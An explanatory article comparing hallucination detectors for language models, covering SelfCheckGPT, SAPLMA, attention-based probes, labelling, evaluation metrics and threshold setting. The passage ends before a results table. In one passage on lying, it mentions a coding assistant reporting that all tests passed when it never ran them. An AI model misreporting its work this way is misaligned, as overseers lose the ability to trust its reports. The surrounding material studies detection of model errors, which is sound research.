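# Detecting hallucinations from repeated samples, hidden layers and attention: SelfCheckGPT, SAPLMA and attention-based methods compared

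## What is being detected, and which signals a language model gives

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it computes from everything before it. This procedure does not check claims against the world, and false sentences come out as fluent as true ones. A *hallucination* is output presented as fact that is either false or unsupported by a text supplied to the model. The definition is limited to output presented as fact because additions are sometimes welcome. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that creative writing and open-ended dialogue may even require material beyond the input.

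A *hallucination detector* gives each answer, sentence or word a score, and a higher score means that a hallucination is more likely. Often there is no reliable source to check a claim against, or no time to search one, so three families of detector use signals from the model itself. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with further answers from the same model. SAPLMA trains a small classifier on the activations of one of the model's layers. Attention-based methods measure how the model distributes weight over the text as it generates an answer.

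Leading models still need such checks. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that 11% of its responses that were not fully correct were wrong answers. The rest were partial answers and refusals. Its net score is 54 on a scale from -100 to 100. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 59% of the questions right and between 4 and 5% wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate, 4%, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Gemini 4 Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

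### False, unsupported or dishonest

Suppose someone asks a model when Google began. An answer of 1989 is false about the world, since the company dates from 1998.

If the user first supplies a document that gives the year as 2001 and asks the model to answer from it, an answer of 1998 is true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) uses this example to show that checking facts and checking faithfulness to a text are separate tasks. If the answer also named Google's first investor and the document did not, that detail would go beyond the document without contradicting it.

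A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. A coding assistant that reports that all tests passed when it never ran them might be lying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats false reports of this kind under deception and measures factual errors separately, on conversations that users had flagged as containing them. Its deception test counts misleading statements but does not establish whether the model intended to mislead. Hallucination detectors do not address intent either. The title of the paper that introduced SAPLMA uses the word "lying", but the classifier learns to separate true statements from false ones, and false statements include errors that are not lies, such as a wrong date given by a model that does not know the right one.

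Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, but they define these terms differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) defines both relative to the source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the first approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination, which may well be true.

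That scheme came from tasks such as summarisation, which always have a source. A chatbot answering from memory has none, so *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefined the terms. It defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the model's training data and intrinsic ones as inconsistent with the input, including claims that the input merely fails to support. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, instead counts unfaithfulness to the training data as intrinsic. According to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), research on large language models, including the SelfCheckGPT paper, uses "hallucination" more narrowly, only for false or unverifiable statements.

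So a true detail that a model adds to a summary is extrinsic for Ji and colleagues, intrinsic for Bang and colleagues, and not a hallucination in the narrower usage. Hajji and colleagues credit their definitions to Ji and colleagues but use the training-data version. They found that detectors based on repeated sampling work on extrinsic hallucinations and generally fail on intrinsic ones. A reader who took "extrinsic" in Ji and colleagues' sense would wrongly conclude that sampling is good at catching unsupported additions to a summary, which Hajji and colleagues class as intrinsic.

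### One short answer inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A short example shows where the signals arise in them. The prompt is "When did Google begin?" and the model answers "Google began in 1998."

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. (Many models split a year into several tokens, but this example treats 1998 as one.) The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates every vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. Just before the model generates the year, the token "in" has 32 hidden states, one per layer, and the later ones combine information about the question, Google and the sentence so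 far.

*Attention heads* do the combining. Every layer contains several of them, 32 in Llama-2-7B, and each head computes how much the current token $t$ should take from each token $j$ up to and including itself:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

The head derives the query vector $q_t$ from the current token and a key vector $k_j$ from each available token; $d$ is the dimension of these vectors. The result $A_{t,j}$ is an *attention weight*, and each head's weights for a given token sum to one. When the model is about to generate the year, one head might put 0.7 of its weight on "Google" and another nearly all of it on the first token of the prompt. Llama-2-7B computes 1,024 such distributions for every token it generates.

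After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state of "in" into one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers, the logits $z_i$, become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

With $T = 1$ this gives the *token probability*, the probability of a token given the prompt and everything written so far. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Google", "began", "in" and "1998" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.6 (invented figures, like those that follow), the answer has a probability of about 0.21. "Began" lowers it the most because "started" and "opened" were also likely, though the choice among these words has no bearing on the date.

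$T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of token more or less random. Suppose that at temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.6 for 1998, 0.3 for 1996 and 0.1 for 2001. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks 1998 every time, so repeated runs give no differences to compare. Above zero, the same prompt can return different answers. Hajji and colleagues, for instance, drew ten answers at temperature 1.0, plus one at 0.1 to approximate the model's confident reply.

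For a single token, sampling only estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. Sampling is more useful for whole sentences, because the probability of a claim is divided among its different wordings, such as "Google began in 1998" and "It started in 1998". Comparing the sampled answers by meaning makes it possible to estimate their combined probability.

The reason to expect a link with truth depends on the signal. If the training texts gave the same year, token probability should be concentrated on that year, whereas a gap in the training data should leave it spread over several candidates. Sampling relies on the same idea, since a well-learnt date should recur across samples and an invented one should vary.

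Detectors use hidden states because the model may compute more about a claim than its output shows. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) cites earlier work that found signals of truthfulness in hidden states, mostly at the tokens that contain the answer. Reading these signals requires a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values while the model itself stays fixed. Probes learn from labelled examples, and van Dijk warns that they tend to pick up correlations specific to their training task.

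Attention is easiest to justify as a signal when the answer has to come from a supplied text. Hajji and colleagues reason that if the attention heads give the document little weight while the model writes the year, the year probably comes from training. The argument is weaker without a document. Van Dijk expects attention to be nearly uniform when the model lacks knowledge, but also expects it to be highly concentrated on misleading tokens in some hallucinations. Concentrated attention could therefore accompany either a correct answer or a hallucination, so van Dijk trains a classifier on correct and incorrect answers to learn which heads matter and whether concentration in each one suggests a correct answer or an incorrect one.

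### Uncertainty and falsehood

Token probabilities and disagreement between samples measure *uncertainty*, which is how widely the model spreads probability over possible continuations. An answer is false when it doesn't match the world. Using uncertainty to detect falsehood works only when the two occur together, but a model can also assign high probability to a false answer or low probability to a true one.

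Bang and colleagues give an example of a confident error. A model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. After the Paris games of 2024 that answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, and further samples would most likely repeat it. Bang and colleagues call this a factual error and not a hallucination, because they judge a model only against its training data and its input. Under the wider definition, which covers any false output presented as fact, it is a hallucination that uncertainty is unlikely to reveal. Van Dijk explains confident errors more generally by noting that training rewards fluent continuations and does not teach calibrated confidence, so a false statement can have a high likelihood.

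A model can also be uncertain when its answers are correct. Asked to name a city in France, it may answer Lyon, Lille or Nantes on different runs, and all three are correct. Researchers call this uncertainty *aleatoric*. It comes from the question, so more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learnt, and it is the kind that should warn of a hallucination. Either kind can produce a low token probability, so the probability alone is not enough to tell them apart.

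In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three open models. The link between uncertainty scores and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Results were better on short factual questions, where every family of scores, averaged over the three models, did better than chance at ranking wrong answers above right ones. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents and checked by human annotators, most scores gave little information about whether an answer contained a hallucination.

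With Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the number of tokens in an answer predicted hallucination better than any of the 46 scores. Token count reached an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer was longer than a randomly chosen sound one about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best uncertainty score reached 0.69. The labelling partly explains this, since one unsupported passage marks a whole answer as hallucinated and a long answer has more room for one. The share of hallucinated answers rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, but among answers of similar length, token count barely separated hallucinated answers from sound ones. Still, anyone who reports a detector's success on answers of very different lengths should show that it beats token count. All three models date from 2023 and the largest has 13 billion parameters, so the weak link between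 uncertainty scores and hallucination may not carry over to current systems. Agnimo and colleagues propose testing larger and more recent models.

### Who can read which signal

Most users of a commercial model see only its text, which rules out many detectors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, distinguishes three levels of access. *Black-box* methods use only the output text. *Grey-box* methods also use token probabilities, which some providers return with the answer. *White-box* methods use hidden states or attention weights, which in practice are available only for open models or one's own.

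In this scheme, SelfCheckGPT is black-box because it needs only the ability to send the same prompt repeatedly. SAPLMA, which reads a hidden layer, and detectors that read attention weights are white-box. Not all papers use the labels this way. Agnimo and colleagues call every method that needs token probabilities white-box, so a method with that label in their comparison may need much less access to the model than one that reads a hidden state.

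With access to a model's weights, researchers can also score an answer after it has been generated. RAGTruth stores the answers but not their token probabilities, so Agnimo and colleagues fed each answer back through the model that had written it and recorded the probability of each token given those before it. They had to use the stored answers because the human labels applied only to those.

In the third family, "attention redistribution" covers two different ideas. The first concerns how the transformer's attention heads shift their weights among earlier tokens during generation. RAUQ, a detector that Hajji and colleagues build on, uses the observation that certain heads give less weight to the immediately preceding token when the model is heading into a wrong continuation. Detecting such changes requires white-box access.

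The other idea, *token reweighting*, gives some tokens more weight than others when a detector combines their uncertainties into one score. In "Google began in 1998", doubt about "1998" should count for more than doubt about "began". SAR, short for "Shifting Attention to Relevance", weights uncertainty by relevance to the meaning. The "attention" in its name does not refer to attention heads, and Li and colleagues class it as grey-box. Some methods combine the two ideas. Agnimo and colleagues describe scores that reweight token probabilities using attention weights, and these scores need white-box access.

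## Labelling answers, scoring a detector and setting its threshold

A detector's score means little until it has been checked against answers whose truth is known. For every detector, the first step is to collect answers from the model it will monitor and label each one true or false. If the model has to answer from a supplied document, "true" means supported by that document. The next steps are to split the labelled answers into parts, compute the detector's scores, measure how well they separate false answers from true ones, and choose a *threshold*, the score above which an answer raises an alarm.

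### Collecting and splitting the answers

Ready-made benchmarks are a risky substitute for the model's own answers because their false answers may be recognisable for reasons unrelated to falsehood. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models and traced much of the field's reported progress to how popular benchmarks were built. A simple comparison of texts, with no access to the model's internals, scored almost perfectly on these benchmarks. Under controlled conditions, most established detectors did little better than chance.

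Scoring one model's text with another model's token probabilities causes a similar problem, because the second model might never have written those sentences. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, object to this practice in the original tests of SelfCheckGPT on annotated biographies.

The collection has to include false answers as well as true ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, in its formal setting, detecting hallucinations from correct statements alone is as hard as identifying an unknown language from examples, while labelled errors make reliable detection possible. The proof concerns whether a model hallucinates at all, not whether a particular answer is false, so it doesn't establish how many errors a practitioner should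 label.

Li and colleagues use a common split of 60% of the answers for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of hallucinations in each part. A probe such as SAPLMA learns from the training part. The validation part is used to choose settings such as the layer to read and the threshold, and the test part is kept for the final evaluation. SelfCheckGPT needs no training, but it still needs separate validation and test answers, because testing a threshold on the answers used to choose it overstates its performance. All answers to the same question should go into the same part. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognising the question instead of detecting errors.

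### Four ways to label an answer

Human annotators can accept any correct wording, and other labelling methods are usually judged against their labels, but annotators don't always agree with each other. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had three people label each of 200 answers and measured their agreement at 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The main drawback of human labelling is cost, since people must label a new set of answers for each new model.

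String matching is the alternative that takes the least work. If the reference answer to "When did Google begin?" is "1998", an exact-match test rejects "Google began in 1998". Searching for "1998" anywhere in the answer avoids that error, but it also accepts "Google began in 1996, not 1998".

Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which researchers developed for judging summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, the score is

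$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

Many studies label an answer true if its ROUGE score against the reference is at least 0.3. Janiak and colleagues give the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". The model's answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", has twelve words and shares one with the reference. It scores 2/13, or 0.15, so it is labelled a hallucination. With a one-word reference, no answer longer than five words can pass. Yet "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes" and passes. Vashurin and colleagues point out that an answer that differs from the reference only by the word "not" would also score highly.

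The fourth method gives another language model, called an *LLM judge*, the question, the reference and the answer, and has it judge whether the answer is correct. An LLM judge can recognise that the sentence about Jane Austen contains the right year, but it can also be wrong, especially when the reference is incomplete. If the reference for "Name a city in France" lists only Lyon, a strict judge may reject Nantes. Li and colleagues therefore describe their labels, which come from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, as a consistent protocol rather than certified facts.

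Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini with the majority view of three annotators. Their reported precision, recall and agreement fit only one set of counts, which is given here. The annotators rejected 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinations. ROUGE rejected 167, including 67 of those 70, so it wrongly rejected 100 acceptable answers. GPT-4o-mini rejected 91, also including 67 of the 70, so it wrongly rejected 24. The sample deliberately over-represented answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so neither error rate applies to ordinary answers. The direction of the errors is still informative, because both methods rejected acceptable answers far more often than they missed hallucinations.

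Janiak and colleagues also compared four other automatic text measures (BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval) with the judge's labels. When the prompt contained no example answers, none of the four agreed with the judge as closely as ROUGE did.

Judges' accuracy also varies by language. Vashurin and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels for individual claims in generated biographies with human labels, and found that they agreed on 98% of the English claims and 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. Even 89% agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. Only 15.6% of the Russian claims were false, so a judge that approved every claim would have agreed with the humans on 84% of them.

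For most projects, an LLM judge is the reasonable choice, provided that people also label a random sample of a few hundred answers. The comparison between the judge's labels and the human ones should count missed errors and mistaken rejections separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which is more common. Random labelling errors pull a detector's measured performance towards chance, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that label noise lowered performance on answers written from retrieved documents. Systematic labelling errors can make a detector look better than it is if its scores follow the same irrelevant feature as the labels.

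### What happened when the labels changed

Answer length is such a feature when the labels come from ROUGE. Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors on three collections of factual questions (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD), using 3,610 to 4,150 questions from each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered the questions. Each model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, the one they labelled, and ten more at 1.0 for the detectors that need samples. They scored each detector twice, once against ROUGE labels with the usual cut-off of 0.3 and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini.

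The table again gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for NQ-Open with no example answers in the prompt. The perplexity score comes from the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, and EigenScore measures how much their hidden states differ.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
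|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

Of the six detectors, perplexity on Mistral fell furthest when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's, from a strong result to one not far above chance. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, but this is the loss divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. But perplexity and semantic entropy on Llama scored slightly higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's, averaged over the three collections.

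The last row explains much of the pattern. With ROUGE labels, counting the words or tokens in an answer beat every real detector on NQ-Open, because ROUGE labels long answers as wrong whether or not they are true. A detector whose scores rise with length benefits for the same reason, and EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding content, and four repetitions raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

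Length was still somewhat useful for detecting wrong answers under the judge's labels. With five short example answers in the prompt, the average length of the ten samples reached a mean AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore. The claim that length rivals sophisticated detectors therefore holds for some of them, but semantic entropy scored higher on both models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may run longer because a model elaborates on an initial mistake, but their experiments didn't test this explanation.

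Both models are small and date from 2024, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the fault in the labels doesn't depend on the model's size, and it would be worse for a model that gives longer answers.

### Answers that decline to answer

"I don't know" makes no factual claim, so it can't be a hallucination, but it isn't a correct answer either. Labelling it as either one distorts the results. A detector can raise its score by recognising stock apologies if refusals count as hallucinations, and a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score if they count as correct.

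Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, so in one test the measured hallucination rate rose even though the model made fewer false claims. On SQuAD, adding five example answers to the prompt raised the share of Llama's answers labelled as hallucinations from 75% to 82%. Refusals rose from 447 to 924 out of 4,150, while wrong answers other than refusals fell from about 64% to 59% of all answers.

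Li and colleagues give the judge a third label, abstention, and exclude those answers when they measure detectors. This is the better rule for testing a detector, but the number of abstentions should still be reported, because if a model declines the hardest questions, the detector is tested only on the easier ones.

### AUROC, AUC-PR and PRR

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one false and one true answer in which the false answer gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector gives two false answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These make six pairs. The false answer at 0.9 scores above all three true ones, and the one at 0.4 scores above 0.3 and 0.1 but below 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

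AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on how common false answers are. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it may not show how many alarms would be mistaken in use.

*AUC-PR*, the area under the precision-recall curve, does reflect this. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of false answers that raise an alarm. One estimate of the area is the average of the precision values at each false answer, going down the list from the highest score. In the example, the first answer is false, so the precision there is 1. The next false answer is third, where two of three alarms are right, so the precision is 0.67. The average is 0.83, which happens to equal the AUROC.

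The chance level of AUC-PR is the share of false answers, here 2 in 5, or 0.4. If we replace each true answer with ten at the same score, the AUROC remains 0.83. But ten true answers now rank between the two false ones, so precision at the second false answer is 2/12, the AUC-PR falls to 0.58 and the chance level falls to 0.06. An AUC-PR therefore can't be interpreted without its chance level.

Changing the labels also changes the AUC-PR expected by chance, which equals the share of false answers. For Mistral on NQ-Open without example answers, 92% of answers were false according to ROUGE and 61% according to the judge. An AUC-PR of 0.9 would therefore be slightly worse than chance with the ROUGE labels and very good with the judge's. Comparing AUC-PR with chance can also reveal errors in reported results. With the ROUGE labels, Janiak and colleagues report an AUC-PR of 0.664 and an AUROC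 of 0.852 for perplexity. When 92% of answers are false, an AUROC that high implies an AUC-PR above 0.9, so the two figures cannot describe the same ranking with false answers as the class to detect. Their AUROC results are safer to use.

Both measures need a yes-or-no label, which is awkward for summaries and translations that are partly right. Researchers often turn a quality score into a label with a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that the choice of cut-off has been arbitrary enough to make studies incomparable. They prefer the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), which works directly with quality scores. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the user withholds the most uncertain ones:

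$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{detector}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under a curve of average quality against the share of answers withheld. A PRR of 1 means the ordering is perfect, 0 means it is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse than random.

In the example, let a true answer have quality 1 and a false one 0. The five answers have an average quality of 0.6. Withholding the false answer scored 0.9 raises the average to 0.75. Withholding the true answer scored 0.5 then lowers it to 0.67, and withholding the false answer scored 0.4 raises it to 1, where it stays. A perfect ordering would give averages of 0.6, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, while random withholding would leave the expected average at 0.6. Taking the mean of each series as its area gives 0.80 for the detector and 0.87 for the perfect ordering, so the PRR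 is 0.75.

Many papers count only the first half of the rejections. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) does so because few applications could withhold more than half of their answers. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when a language-model agent should defer, uses the same limit so that heavy rejection doesn't inflate the quality. In the five-answer example, stopping after two rejections lowers the PRR from 0.75 to 0.39, so PRR values are comparable only if they use the same limit.

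### The threshold and the base rate

These measures don't determine which threshold to use. In the five-answer example, a threshold of 0.6 catches one false answer and flags no true ones. A threshold of 0.35 catches both false answers but also flags the true answer that scored 0.5. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed error does, how much work a needless check takes, and the share of answers that are false, known as the *base rate*.

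Suppose 10% of 1,000 answers are false, and a detector catches 80% of the false answers but wrongly flags 20% of the true ones. It flags 80 of the 100 false answers and 180 of the 900 true ones, so only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Share of answers false | Right alarms | Mistaken alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are false |
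|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 320 | 120 | 73% | 14% |

The detector has the same two error rates in all three rows. When 40% of answers are false, most alarms are right, but an answer without an alarm is much more likely to be false than when 10% are. Differences of this size in the share of false answers are common. In Janiak and colleagues' study, Llama failed to answer correctly on 29% of the TriviaQA questions and 75% of the SQuAD questions when the prompt contained no example answers. If a detector is tested on a benchmark where most answers are false, a larger share of its alarms will usually be mistaken when it is used on a model that is mostly right.

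One way to set the threshold is to match it to review capacity. If staff can review 50 of every 1,000 answers, the threshold is the score that separates the top 5% of validation answers from the rest. Another way is to choose a required recall, such as catching 80% of false answers, and use the highest threshold that achieves it on the validation answers. The second method needs many labelled false answers. If 10% of 200 validation answers are false, there are only 20 to measure recall on. If the detector catches 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 58% to 92%.

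Costs can also decide the matter directly, if the detector's score is a reliable probability that the answer is false. An alarm is then worthwhile when that probability exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{alarm}}$ is the cost of a mistaken alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed error. If a missed error costs nine times as much as a mistaken alarm, the threshold is 0.1.

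### Calibration and moving to a new model or task

Raw scores are rarely probabilities. A perplexity score has no upper limit, and a probe can output 0.9 for a group of answers when only half of them are false. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency of false answers, so that about 30% of answers with a score of 0.3 are false. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

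Calibration requires labelled answers that were not used to train the detector. Vashurin and colleagues describe two methods for calibrating confidence against answer quality, which also work for the probability that an answer is false. The first sorts the answers into bins by raw score and gives every answer in a bin a probability equal to the share of false answers there. If 12 of the 40 answers in a bin are false, each gets a probability of 0.3. This method can give answers with higher raw scores a lower probability if their bin happens to contain a smaller share of false answers. The second method, isotonic regression, prevents this by fitting a curve that never falls as the raw score rises.

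Calibrated probabilities hold only under the conditions in which they were measured. The simplest change is in the base rate. In the table, at a base rate of 10%, an alarm has a 31% chance of being right, or odds of 80 to 180. Raising the base rate to 40% multiplies the odds of a false answer by six, so the odds that an alarm is right also rise sixfold, to 480 to 180, or a 73% chance. This correction requires only the new base rate, but it assumes that the detector still catches 80% of false answers and flags 20% of true ones.

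A new model or task usually breaks that assumption. A model that phrases its answers more freely has lower token probabilities even when it is right, and longer answers raise any score that increases with length. The old threshold may then flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. Recalibrating on newly labelled answers can correct this if false answers still tend to score higher than true ones, but sometimes they don't. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that every detector they tested was close to random on data unlike its training data. No threshold can separate true answers from false ones if the scores rank them randomly. The AUROC should therefore be measured on the new answers first, and a new threshold set only if the detector still does clearly better than both chance and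 answer length.

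## Checking an answer against further samples: SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) relies on the expectation that learnt facts recur across a model's answers while invented details vary.

The model first generates the *main answer*, the one to check, at temperature 0. It then answers the same prompt $N$ more times at temperature 1, so that these *samples* can differ from the main answer and from each other. Manakul and colleagues drew 20. The detector splits the main answer into sentences and compares each sentence with each sample, which makes 160 comparisons for an answer of eight sentences. If $x_i^n$ is the inconsistency between sentence $i$ and sample $n$, from 0 for full support to 1 for none, the sentence's score is the average

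$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

and the score of the whole answer is the average over its sentences. A low score means only that the model reproduces the claim reliably, which it can also do with a falsehood.

### Five ways to compare a sentence with a sample

Manakul and colleagues tried five methods of comparison. In the *prompt version*, a language model answers whether a given sample supports a given sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5.

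Suppose a model writes the biography of a little-known chemist, and one sentence of the main answer gives her birthplace as Leiden. Five samples might produce these replies:

| Birthplace in the sample | Checker's reply | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden | Yes | 0 |
| Delft | No | 1 |
| None given | No | 1 |
| "Near Leiden" | Neither Yes nor No | 0.5 |
| Utrecht | No | 1 |

The sentence scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.7. The sample that gives no birthplace raises the score as much as the ones that give a different town, because a text that omits a claim doesn't support it. This is reasonable if the model invented Leiden for this one answer, but omissions also raise the score of a true detail that the model mentions only occasionally.

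Omissions are less of a problem when the question asks for a single name. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a paper on training models to verify their own facts, uses this single-name version of the method as a baseline. The baseline takes one answer at temperature 0 and several samples at temperature 1, and has a model judge whether each sample names the same entity as the answer. It returns the answer if at least half of the samples agree with it and otherwise abstains.

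The *NLI version* replaces the language model with a much smaller classifier. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and the last case is called "neutral". The classifier computes a logit for each of the three classes. Manakul and colleagues feed it the sample and the sentence, and then use only the logits for entailment ($z_e$) and contradiction ($z_c$):

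$$x_i^n = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e)+\exp(z_c)}$$

Dropping the neutral class keeps the value between 0 and 1, but it makes the score erratic when a sample neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. Suppose the classifier gives the sample without a birthplace 96% for neutral, 3% for contradiction and 1% for entailment. The formula returns 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. If the contradiction and entailment figures were swapped, it would return 0.25. The first score suggests that the sentence is hallucinated and the second that it is supported, although the classifier is almost certain in both cases that the sample is neutral.

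Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) include two simple alternatives among the scores they compare in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. One uses the plain probability of entailment, so an omission counts against the sentence, and the inconsistency in the example would be 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The other uses the plain probability of contradiction, so an omission does not count against the sentence, and the inconsistency would be 0.03. The choice should depend on the prompt. If every good answer ought to contain the claim, its absence from the samples is a warning sign. If the request is open, such as "Tell me about this chemist", the model may pick different details each time, so only contradictions are clear evidence against a claim.

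The *question-answering version* turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, such as where the chemist was born, with four options. An answering model picks an option once from the main answer and once from each sample, and the detector counts matches and mismatches. Manakul and colleagues assume that a match has a probability of 0.8 if the sentence is true and 0.2 if it is false. With $m$ matches and $k$ mismatches, and with true and false equally likely beforehand, the probability that the sentence is false is

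$$\frac{4^k}{4^m+4^k}$$

The formula gives 0.8 for three mismatches and two matches, whereas simple counting would give 0.6. For twelve mismatches and eight matches, the same proportion, the formula gives 0.996. It treats the samples as independent evidence, so its score moves quickly towards 0 or 1 as samples are added. Manakul and colleagues also reduce the weight of a sample from which the question looks unanswerable, so the sample without a birthplace would hardly count. This adjustment improved the results. Without it, the formula did slightly worse than simple counting.

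The *BERTScore version* measures the similarity of two sentences by matching the vectors that a small language model produces for their tokens. For each sample, it finds the sentence most similar to the one being checked, and the inconsistency is one minus that similarity. Similarity is a poor substitute for agreement, because "She was born in Leiden" and "She was born in Delft" share nearly every word but contradict each other. Li and colleagues include this version in their benchmark and average the sentence scores to get one score per answer.

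The *n-gram version* uses no trained model. It pools the main answer with the samples and counts how often each token, or short sequence of tokens, occurs. The most successful form scores a sentence by its rarest single token, using the negative logarithm of that token's share of the pool. A main answer and 20 samples of 185 tokens each make a pool of about 3,900 tokens. If "Leiden" occurs once in every passage, its score is 5.2, and if it occurs only in the main answer, its score is 8.3. An unusual adverb found only there would also score 8.3, although it has no bearing on any fact.

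### The original test on GPT-3 biographies

In 2023 there was no standard collection of model-written hallucinations to test on, so Manakul and colleagues built one. They drew 238 subjects, mostly people, from WikiBio, a set of Wikipedia introductions. They used only the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure subjects. They then had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject.

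Human annotators judged 761 of the 1,908 sentences entirely wrong, 631 partly wrong and 516 accurate, so 73% were non-factual. Two people labelled each of 201 sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for agreement on whether a sentence was accurate. Where the two disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the harsher label.

The table shows AUC-PR and the Pearson correlation multiplied by 100. The middle column leaves out 32 passages that GPT-3 had invented from start to finish, and counts only entirely wrong sentences as hallucinations. The last column compares passage scores with the average of the human labels.

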